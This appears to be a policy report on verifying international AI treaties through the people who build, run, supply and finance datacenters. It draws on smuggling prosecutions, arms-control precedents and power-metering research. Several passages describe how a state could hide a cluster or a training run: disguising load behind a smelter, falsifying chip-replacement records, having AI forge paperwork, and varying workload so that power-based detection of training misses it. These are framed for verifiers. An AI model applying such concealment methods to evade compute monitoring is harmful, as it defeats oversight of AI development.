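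Building work on this scale is hard for a town's residents to miss. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) forecast that construction employment around Abilene would be about twice its normal level from June 2025 to April 2026. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the average rent was almost $2,600 a month, up nearly 50% in a year, and that many residents blamed the datacenter. A government could avoid some of these effects by building on a closed military base and housing the workers there, but it would still need the workers.

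Datacenters also need people to install the chips. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was long enough to fill Building 1 with 50,000 chips. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 700 racks, which an installer could count by walking along the aisles.

After that, the number of people falls sharply. The Development Corporation of Abilene expected 400 direct jobs at the eight buildings, or at least 50 in each (*Project Radiance*, 2025). Construction Owners, a trade publication, gave a figure of about 300, roughly the staff of a large supermarket. Oracle told Hunt and colleagues that it expected 1,000. The table compares these figures with the 824 MW that the computing equipment uses.

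| Phase and source | People | People per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, highest figure (Souders) | 9,000 | 10.9 |
| Operation, forecast (Oracle, in Hunt and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Operation, forecast (Development Corporation of Abilene) | 400 | 0.5 |
| Operation, forecast (Construction Owners) | 300 | 0.4 |

The operating figures are forecasts, and they are hard to compare. An Oracle (2025) fact sheet, marked confidential but available on a congressman's website, lists nearly 1,700 ongoing jobs, but that includes an expansion next door that OpenAI later gave up. Even if Oracle's 1,000 is right, running the site takes only a ninth as many people as building it did. A verifier therefore has the best chance of hearing about a hidden cluster during construction, or afterwards from builders who have left. Some of them leave unhappily. A case manager at an Abilene homeless shelter told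 Hunt and colleagues about calls from workers who had been fired from the datacenter and were stranded in the city.

The people who stay have narrower jobs. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) describes technicians, engineers who maintain the electrical and cooling systems, security teams, and logistics staff who receive shipments and order parts. Abilene also needs operators for its gas turbines. Technicians know how many chips the site has and how many they have replaced. Logistics staff know what arrived, cooling engineers know how much heat the halls give off, and guards know which lorries left at night.

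### Why they can't tell what a model is for

Cluster managers, who assign the chips, come closest to knowing. They can see which customer or project holds a group of chips, and for how long. At Abilene this knowledge is probably split, because Oracle's managers may see only that OpenAI has a whole building, while OpenAI's staff divide it among projects. Early in 2025 the trade publication DCD found it hard to say who was in charge, because OpenAI had operational responsibility for Stargate but Oracle appeared to run the datacenter.

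Nobody else on the site can learn much about what a model is being trained to do. During training, the chips process some data, compare the result with a target, exchange corrections and start again, millions of times. This looks much the same in a server hall whether the model is learning to predict how proteins fold or to break into banks' computers. The differences are in the data and in how the developer scores the model's answers, which are stored in files that a technician has no reason to open and usually no permission to open. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, could photograph equipment that experts recognised as part of a weapons programme, but photographs of every rack at Abilene would reveal nothing about the model.

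Baker and colleagues reach a similar result by listing who would know about each kind of violation. For a hidden cluster, the list includes construction, maintenance and security staff, and the suppliers of chips and energy. For undeclared work on a declared cluster, it includes the cluster's managers but not its builders or guards. If the inspected party has declared a training run but lied about the model, the list includes researchers, engineers, officials and whoever helped to fool the monitoring equipment, but no datacenter staff. Automated AI research would remove most of the researchers and engineers, and datacenter staff couldn't replace them as sources because they don't know about this kind of violation.

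### How replaceable they are

Prefabrication has already moved some of the work off site. Construction Digest reported that Rosendin, an electrical contractor for Crusoe, produced 60% of the electrical infrastructure for its project through a subsidiary that makes modular power systems, and so needed much less labour. Factory workers can count the power modules but may not know where they are going.

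Software has also taken over a large part of running a cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days but needed significant human intervention only three times. Automated systems handled the rest, mostly by restarting the work. But they could not repair hardware, and faulty chips or chip memory caused about half of the interruptions.

If each of those 210 or so faults had been permanent and nothing had been repaired, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or nearly 9% in a year. The chips sat in servers of eight, so if one dead chip had put its whole server out of use, Meta would have lost about a tenth of the servers in 54 days and nearly a third in six months. These rough estimates are too high because some faults clear after a restart, and newer chips may fail more or less often. Still, they suggest that a state willing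 to lose some chips could run a hidden cluster for a few months with almost no technicians, but would struggle to do so for years.

Microsoft has shown that ordinary servers can run for longer without people. In 2018 it sank about 860 of them off the Orkney Islands in a sealed cylinder, and when it raised them two years later, they had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. It did not continue with the idea. AI chips run much hotter, and a state that wanted to hide them underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, as Baker and colleagues point out. That company's staff would then know about the cluster.

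Robots have made less difference so far. Novva, a datacenter company in Utah, has used four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics to patrol its halls and take temperature readings. Replacing a chip is harder, since a robot has to pull a heavy tray out of a crowded rack, unplug its cables and put everything back. Pitcock wrote in March 2026 that Oracle expected to hire nearly 8,000 people for its AI datacenters in four states.

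However, any one of these people is easy to replace, even where the job itself is secure. Oracle trains local residents as technicians, and Pitcock describes the work as open to people with any level of education and no industry experience. A government that distrusted its civilian technicians could train soldiers instead. It would have more trouble replacing its high-voltage engineers, but it could choose them for loyalty and watch them closely.

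### Sites that make their own power

A datacenter that generates all its own power has no utility whose staff could report on it, and companies have begun to adopt on-site generation for commercial reasons. The wait for a grid connection can be long, so at least three of the seven Stargate sites will use their own gas plants. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Abilene was running on a mix of its own gas power and grid power. According to Oracle's fact sheet, a site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will have its own gas turbines and be independent of the local grid, but Abilene was the only Stargate site operating in April.

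xAI went further in Memphis, where it ran gas turbines at its datacenter while it waited for more grid power. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew over the site with a thermal camera and counted 33 turbines giving off heat. xAI had applied for permits for 15. A verifier could learn two things from this. A company can generate a great deal of power without asking the utility or, for a while, the regulator. But turbines are hot, loud and dirty, and in a country where people can hire a plane and complain to the press, somebody will probably notice them.

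A site with its own power plant also depends on turbine makers, a gas supplier and the plant's operators, all of whom know roughly how much power the plant can produce. Disputes with these suppliers can become public. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer of its New Mexico site a force majeure notice because of energy delays, formally claiming that events outside a party's control had disrupted the contract (Wheatley 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). In a state project, all of these suppliers might be part of the army.

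### Comparing staff records with the meter

Scher and Thiergart recommend site visits on which inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A verifier with that access could also ask for staff rosters, maintenance logs, records of chip replacements and power contracts. The inspected party wrote all of these, so each proves little on its own. They are more useful together, especially alongside readings from a meter that the verifier controls.

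Each Abilene building has about 50,000 chips and 103 MW for computing equipment, or about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. If an operator declared 40,000 chips in such a building but the meter showed 100 MW during busy hours, the declared chips would account for 80 MW, and the other 20 MW would be enough for 10,000 more. The estimate is crude, because a chip's power use depends on the work it is doing. It also requires a meter close to the racks, since a meter at the site entrance includes the cooling, which varies with the weather.

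Rosters and logs help explain the power readings. If Building 5 is logged as closed for two weeks of repairs, its load should fall almost to zero and its technicians should be working elsewhere. If the load stays up and the night shift keeps coming in, the verifier can ask the people on that shift why. It could also check the roster against overhead images. Epoch AI judged whether each building at Abilene had opened partly by counting the cars parked outside.

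An operator could falsify replacement records to divert working chips to a hidden cluster. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a site with 400,000 chips would replace up to 36,000 a year, so exaggerating that number by a tenth would free up to 3,600 working chips. The verifier should ask to see the dead chips, or match their serial numbers with the purchase records that buyers and suppliers hold. A technician who had removed healthy chips would know something was wrong, unless a manager had told them it was an upgrade.

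Power contracts mainly show how much electricity a site plans to use. If a site has contracted for another 300 MW from next spring but has declared no new building, inspectors would have reason to ask why. For a site with its own turbines, the gas contract provides the same information.

Fast meter readings can also show whether a site is training a model. Each training cycle takes about a second, and the chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results. Thousands of chips do this together, so the site's load rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to find this rhythm in simulated readings from a site that had declared only inference, meaning the use of finished models. The rhythm drifts because every cycle lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they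 overheat. To follow the drift, the paper uses a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar that finds the most likely path of a changing frequency through noise.

With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a whole day the tracker still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, an operator who used this method also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

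This is more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's judgment that it would probably be difficult to classify work from power readings if a state was trying to cheat. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real datacenter, and in their simulation the main training run took up 90% of the AI load. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm. The tracker detects only the rhythm of training, so a verifier would still not know what the model was learning.

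Staff could help resolve an alarm. The cluster manager should be able to say which project had the chips at the time, and the technicians should remember whether anyone was running hardware tests. Drift in the rhythm might provide another check. If a technician logged replacing an overheating chip at three in the morning, and that chip had been slowing a training run, the rhythm should speed up soon afterwards. Somebody would have to test this at a real site before a verifier could rely on it.

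Faking a consistent set of rosters, logs and contracts used to take many clerks, any of whom could expose the fraud. AI systems could now write the whole set, including realistic spelling mistakes. A verifier therefore needs some evidence that the inspected party didn't write, such as its own meter readings or a technician's account of last week's repairs, given in person and without notes. It also has to tell the staff enough for them to recognise a lie. An electrician can't report that a building is missing from a declaration they have never seen, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of the declaration that relate to their work.

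### When the state runs the power system

Evidence from a utility is weaker if the inspected party owns the utility. In China, for example, state-owned companies run the grid, and they would presumably obey a government order to leave a datacenter out of their records. A verifier could then trust those records no more than the government's own declaration. Private ownership is only a partial safeguard, since a government can also cite national security to order a private utility to keep quiet.

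Still, the records of a power grid are not easy to falsify. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so the engineers who balance the grid need to know about a load of several hundred megawatts even if nobody else does. A state that lied about the load would have to keep one set of figures for the control room and another for the verifier. The planners who approved the connection, the crews who built the lines and the control-room staff would all have seen something that didn't match the public version. This would add to the number of people with something to reveal, though they would not be independent witnesses.

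At a declared cluster, the verifier can install its own meter instead of relying on the utility, as Kimpson and colleagues propose. To find a hidden cluster, it can look for the power equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states can broadly track each other's investments in power and compute without any cooperation, but can't reliably tell what the computers are doing. Epoch AI was able to follow the construction of a 1,000 MW substation and a row of gas turbines at Abilene in satellite images.

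Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find datacenters above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, but may miss smaller ones. A 0.1 MW datacenter, enough for about 100 H100s, fits into a shipping container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected.

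A state could also hide a cluster of that size behind another large user of electricity. An aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts around the clock, with its own substation and plenty of waste heat. If the state closed part of the smelter and put chips in the empty halls, the load on the grid might hardly change, and the grid engineers could honestly report nothing unusual. The smelter's own electricians would know, because they would have rewired the halls, but a verifier might not think to interview them.

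## Chip buyers, lenders and accountants

A hidden cluster needs chips as well as power, and a state that can't make enough chips has to buy them. The purchase involves people at other companies, often in other countries, who keep their own records of it. Few of them know what the chips will compute, but together they know how many there are, who paid and where they went. The table follows a large order from the buyer's request to the year-end audit.

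| Step | Who usually signs | Main document | What a verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Head of procurement or finance | Purchase order | Model, quantity, price, delivery address |
| Chip designer | Sales and compliance managers | Sales contract and customer file | Who claims to be the final user |
| Server maker | Shipping manager | Packing list with serial numbers | Which chips went into which servers |
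| Freight agent | Forwarder or warehouse manager | Bill of lading (the carrier's receipt) | Weight, number of pallets, route, recipient |
| Customs | Exporter or its agent | Export declaration | Stated contents, value and destination |
| Lender | Officers of the borrower and the bank | Loan agreement with a list of collateral | Who owns the chips and who is paying for them |
| Insurer | Underwriter | Policy with a list of sites | Where the equipment is and what it is worth |
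| Auditor | Audit partner | Audit opinion and working papers | Whether the accounts match the chips and the money |

Procurement staff may know only a project's code name, so the purchase order contains little information about what the chips are for. The chip designer, usually Nvidia, has a reason to ask more, because selling to a front company could break US export rules. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Anyone smuggling these chips into China must hide where they are going, as a state building a hidden cluster would, so smuggling cases are the closest thing to a test of whether these records would help a verifier.

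Nvidia's checks seem to have worked in one alleged smuggling case. Prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy restricted chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). They wanted 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, according to The Daily Signal. According to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro tipped off the authorities. Nvidia told reporters that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (CRN, *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

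Lenders care where the chips are because they may have to seize them. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral. An American lender normally registers such a claim publicly, so that other lenders know the chips are already pledged. Insurers also want the chips' address, since they need to know how much they would lose in one fire.

A verifier should copy the way auditors confirm a client's bank balance. They write directly to the bank, because the client could have forged its copy of the statement. The auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out not to exist.

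Auditors look for errors that would matter to investors. For a company with $200 billion of assets, an auditor might treat anything under 0.5%, or $1 billion, as too small to matter. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips. A verifier would need a much lower threshold, and would have to count chips as well as dollars.

### Why the other side wants a person

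AI could do most of the work in this chain. It can compare suppliers, draft a loan agreement, fill in an export declaration and keep the accounts. People keep these jobs mainly because, as with banks and utilities, the other side of a deal wants a person it can hold responsible. Conspiring to break US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, so a compliance manager deciding whether to release a shipment wants a named person at the buyer to vouch for where the chips are going.

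Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would create a compliance post reporting to its chief executive and its board, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The chief executive was due to appear before the House of Representatives the next day to discuss export controls.

These outsiders are also more likely to talk than the executives who ordered a violation. Suppose that one person at each of the seven steps after the buyer knows something is wrong, and that each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The verifier then has a 52% chance of hearing about it, compared with just under 10% for the ten executives and approvers considered earlier. Both results rest on invented chances of each person reporting. The more doubtful assumption is that a freight agent or an underwriter would know something was wrong at all, since most of the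 work of a smuggling scheme goes into hiding it from them.

### Adapters from New Jersey

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* made public an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

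A related case shows what the false papers looked like and who could tell they were false. In *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025), a special agent at the US Department of Commerce, gave the evidence against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent. The claims about Yuan are allegations. On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of a logistics company that stored and repacked goods for a Chinese client. The client's orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but left out the contents, which such paperwork normally includes. But the representative had been present when the client's "engineers" opened a shipment, saw that everything in it was marked Nvidia, and took photographs.

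The representative also told the agents that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on their way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two men at the warehouse cover the Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that appears not to exist. One of the men said the change was for "export purposes", then decided not to discuss it. The government detained equipment worth more than $30 million.

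Customs data also contained traces of the scheme. US exporters must file a declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for anything that needs a licence. Since March, a New York shipping company had been declaring "adapter groups" and similar goods bound for an air freight facility near Toronto. It stated that no licence was required and left the export classification blank. The American company named as the exporter in the Canadian shipments had an address in a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Software could easily flag that combination, but thousands of honest exporters also send ordinary components to Canada, so a flag would be much weaker evidence than the warehouse representative's photographs.

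The smugglers also relied on people. They believed that the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered $1 million to get them back, but only after someone had inspected them. Yuan allegedly supplied the inspectors, including at least four of his own employees, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. When the others asked whether his company's parent could write the $1 million cheque, he replied that the amount was large and difficult. Agents approached another employee of his company, who had removed Nvidia labels from a separate batch of chips. That employee agreed to give information without payment or leniency.

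### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

The largest alleged scheme involved insiders at the server maker Supermicro. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the US Department of Justice accuses Wally Liaw, a co-founder and director, of conspiring with Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. Much of the equipment allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes, including $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At the assumed $50,000 per chip, the $510 million would be about 10,000 chips, enough for the large-scale training runs that matter most for a treaty.

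As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Prosecutors also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough datacenter space for its purchases. The compliance staff worked for the same company as the people allegedly deceiving them, one of whom had co-founded it.

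EconoTimes reported that the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working replicas. In December, the day before a Department of Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions.

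Counting boxes and reading stickers is therefore a poor way to check a purchase record. Inspectors would do better to pick servers at random and switch them on. Even if only a tenth of the 2,107 had been replicas, testing 30 would have found at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The inspectors could also have asked the landlord about the leases and asked why hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of scarce equipment was still in boxes.

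Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. His agreement, dated 12 November 2026, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, describes itself as a victim of the deception.

In another case, government monitoring seems to have come first. The US Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, a datacenter company in Singapore, in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and by November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). That is a long time for a verifier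 to wait if a training run takes only months.

These cases show that paperwork alone is easy to fake. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege falsified papers and fake contracts, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The supposed buyer was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. The cases can't show how often suppliers, warehouse staff or data analysts catch a smuggler, because schemes that succeed don't reach court.

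### Paying for tips

Someone in a warehouse who suspects smuggling has little to gain by reporting it and may lose a customer. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill before the US Congress that Senator Rounds introduced in April 2025, would pay such people for reporting. According to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the senator's office, the bill would set up a secure reporting platform at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, and fund the rewards from fines on violators. Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each carried out transactions worth more than $100 million.

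The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and in June 2026 it was pending in the House of Representatives, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). That month its House sponsor, Representative Kean, proposed an amendment, *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* (2026), that would attach it to a larger bill. Nobody can claim a reward under the bill unless it becomes law.

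An informant would get between 10% and 30% of the fine. Under the House version, the fine must exceed $1 million and the government must collect it, but the informant doesn't have to be a US citizen (PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Including foreigners matters because much of the purchase chain is abroad. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. A $160 million scheme could in theory bring a fine of $320 million and a reward of $32 million to $96 million, but a front company may have no money left to collect.

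The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a research institute that supports the bill, compares the bill to the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. The comparison is reasonable for companies with assets in the United States. But a government that had secretly broken a treaty would probably not pay a fine, so a verifier offering similar rewards would need the money in advance.

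### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Purchase records have exposed a secret weapons programme before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's biological weapons, among others. Iraq admitted to some military research but denied producing any weapons. Inspectors who visited its laboratories could not prove otherwise, partly because the equipment that makes vaccines or animal feed can also make anthrax.

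The inspectors then turned to growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. They learned from supplier countries that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988. UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them about two centuries. Iraq had also bought the medium in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals buy it in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils after opening.

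About 17 tonnes of the medium were missing. Iraqi officials said that the health ministry had sent it to the provinces and rioters had destroyed it in 1991. On 1 July 1995 Iraq gave up that story and admitted producing biological agents for weapons. It did not admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them until after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August.

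The sellers' records were valuable because Iraq couldn't rewrite them. They let UNSCOM challenge Iraq's official account before any senior insider had talked. But they couldn't show what Iraq had done with the medium, and the rest emerged only after an insider defected. The purchases were also seven years old by the time the inspectors examined them.

A verifier couldn't copy the method exactly, because nobody can say how many AI chips a country needs for civilian purposes. It would have to compare purchases with declarations instead:

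chips that should be present = opening stock + purchases − sales − chips scrapped.

Suppose a country declares 1,000,000 chips at the start of the year, its foreign suppliers report selling it 200,000 more, and it reports selling none and scrapping 50,000. Its declared clusters should then contain 1,150,000. If inspectors find 1,120,000, the country has 30,000 chips to explain. An error of 3% in the opening count could produce the same gap, so that count matters as much as the later purchases. Chips that arrived through a front company abroad would not appear in the calculation unless the verifier also balanced the accounts of the country where that company operates.

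### Where the purchase chain ends

Purchase records show new hardware but, like budgets, they don't show a training run on chips that a company already owns. If a company rents chips from a cloud provider, the purchase records name the provider, and only the rental contract and invoices name the company. Buyers, lenders and accountants can therefore mainly help detect hidden clusters.

Chip buyers, lenders and accountants help less if the inspected party makes its own chips. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC, a partly state-owned company, manufactures them. If a state-owned bank finances a purchase and a state-owned insurer covers it, there may be no outsiders at any stage. The closest independent sources of evidence would then be the foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines, such as the Dutch company ASML. Their sales and service records could help a verifier estimate how many chips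 a factory was able to make, but not how many it had made or where they went.

Chinese demand for foreign chips has persisted despite the country's policy of self-sufficiency. Taiwanese prosecutors alleged in August 2026 that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reported. In November the US Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Each licence application puts more names and addresses on record, but the applications will continue only as long as buyers want American chips.

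Automation also removes people who might notice a suspicious purchase. Accounting software has long been able to approve payment when an order, a delivery note and an invoice match. In 2021, Walmart began using a chatbot to negotiate with some of its suppliers. AI agents could handle a whole purchase, so a clerk who might have wondered why a property company wanted servers would no longer see the order. The seller and the bank would still have their own records, which the buyer's AI system couldn't alter. The danger is greater if the buyer and seller collude, as prosecutors allege people at Supermicro and its customer did, because automation would let them keep both sets of records consistent with fewer human accomplices.

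### Which signatures still need a person

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' software agents can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. One company's AI system could therefore order 10,000 chips and another's could accept the order. Software can also prepare and send the export declaration. The exporter must authorise its agent to file, and knowingly filing false information is a crime. Investigators can therefore look for a responsible person even if nobody typed the form.

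Some export licence applications must include a statement of the goods' destination and use, signed by officials of the foreign buyer and the final user. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its annual and quarterly accounts. British law requires the senior auditor to sign the audit report in their own name. In the United States the audit firm signs, but it must name the lead partner in a separate filing with the regulator.

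Banks and insurers require signatures mostly by choice. For a large loan, the borrower's officers usually sign certificates confirming, for example, that the collateral exists and that they know of no default. The lender can waive this requirement.

The law therefore best protects the signatures of executives and auditors, who may sign the accounts months after the chips arrived and may never have seen them. The warehouse representative in New Jersey had seen the chips, but no law requires a company to employ someone who opens the boxes.

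## Declarations and interviews

A treaty can require signatures that domestic law does not. It can require the person who counts the chips to sign the count, and give the verifier a right to question that person later. Arms control treaties have relied on written declarations for decades. Inspectors have far less experience with interviews, and much of that experience comes from Iraq and Iran, whose governments often did not want to help.

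### What states declare now

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets civilian industry make many substances that could go into them. Companies report to an authority in their own country, and the state sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A plant must appear in the declaration if it handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical, often one tonne a year. Before each year, states declare what their plants expect to make, and afterwards they declare what the plants made. Inspectors then visit some of the plants and compare what they find with the declarations.

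The convention also lets inspectors interview a plant's staff, but the state's representatives sit in and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari explain in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to accuse a country with a powerful patron.

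A nuclear facility gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of its uranium and plutonium, with the quantity, form and location of each item, and the agency checks whether the totals balance. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that most states have accepted, also requires a state to describe every building on its nuclear sites, its factories for centrifuge parts, its related research and its plans for the next ten years. The state updates most of this once a year and reports exports of specialised equipment every quarter. Inspectors can ask to see a place at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. The protocol doesn't list interviews among the things they may do there.

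The IAEA compares a state's declarations with inspectors' measurements and with outside information such as news reports and trade data. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) credits this cross-checking with making the system work.

A false declaration is useful to a verifier because it commits the state to a story that evidence can disprove. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had done only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. By 1995 UN inspectors had evidence that it had done much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). UNMOVIC was the UN commission that took over inspecting Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes in 1999.

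Iraq's December 2002 declaration ran to 12,000 pages but largely recycled old material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. By then the inspectors had stopped trusting Iraq's statements. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes how Iraq's early falsehoods turned their work from checking declarations into detective work, and left Iraq almost unable to convince them even when it was telling the truth.

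### An AI declaration, role by role

Most proposals for AI declarations cover machines and training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest a registry of AI chips, which owners would update at every sale, and a registry of datacenters, perhaps including any that draws more than a megawatt. They think states could set up both within a year if they had the political will that the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Krawec proposes a confidential hardware inventory for each datacenter but rates it as hard to achieve for now because no international body exists to receive it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a US-China agreement under which each side would declare in advance any training run above a certain size.

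A verifier that relies on the people AI development still needs would also need to know who they are. At the executive level, the declaration could name the company officers and government officials responsible for each AI project. They would sign a statement that the attached list of large training runs is complete. A single missing run would disprove that statement.

The approvers' part would be a register of everyone who may authorise a run on each cluster, with their deputies and the dates when their authority began and ended. For each run, it would give the approver's name, the date, the compute requested and the starting model. The starting model matters because a company could otherwise split one large run into several small ones. The register should also include refusals, since the verifier will want to ask about them.

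Each site manager would sign a declaration listing the site's address, the number and type of chips, the maximum power supply, any generators and the building work planned for the coming year. It would also name the heads of the electrical, cooling and security teams and give the number of staff on each shift. Buyers would list every purchase, sale and disposal of chips, with serial numbers and the names of the supplier, carrier and lender. The suppliers, carriers and lenders, ideally from another country, would send the verifier their own lists.

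The cluster manager would account for how the chips were used. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Suppose the manager declares 130 million for training, 60 million for running finished models and 16 million for repairs and idle time. The remaining 10 million chip-hours would keep about 4,600 chips busy for the whole quarter, enough for the kind of large-scale use a treaty would probably cover. The manager would have to explain the gap or correct the figures.

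The Chemical Weapons Convention's pairing of forecasts and results would suit compute well. A company would declare its planned large runs before each quarter and its actual runs afterwards, and the verifier could ask the person who approved the runs about any difference. Companies could declare site details once a year, but they should tell the verifier within days if an approver or cluster manager changes. Otherwise, a company could avoid questions by repeatedly replacing the person who had to answer them.

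Declarations would not list a hidden cluster. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that inspections of AI developers could easily be evaded by doing the work in an organisation that never registered as a developer. A declaration helps against this only if someone outside the project, such as a carrier or an electrician, knows of chips that should have been declared but were not.

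### What a signature adds

A company can send the verifier an accurate chip count without anyone's name on it, but if someone signs it, an interviewer knows whom to question. The interviewer can ask how the signatory arrived at 100,000, who supplied the figure for Building 5, and what the signatory checked personally. If the signatory relied on a colleague, the verifier can interview that person too. If an AI system produced the figure and nobody checked it, the verifier learns that the signature is worth very little. The form should therefore require signatories to state which people and AI systems they relied on.

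The best-known model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, chief executives and finance chiefs certify that they have read their company's reports, that to their knowledge the reports contain no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and fraud. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can get ten years in prison under section 906, or twenty if the act was wilful. Many executives protect themselves by first asking their subordinates to sign similar statements, which creates a chain of named people down through the company.

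Certification helped to expose a fraud at HealthSouth, an American hospital company whose executives had been inflating its profits for years. Weston Smith, the finance chief, certified the accounts in August 2002, although he later testified that he had first tried to resign to avoid signing. In March 2003 he went to prosecutors, and he pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in 2005.

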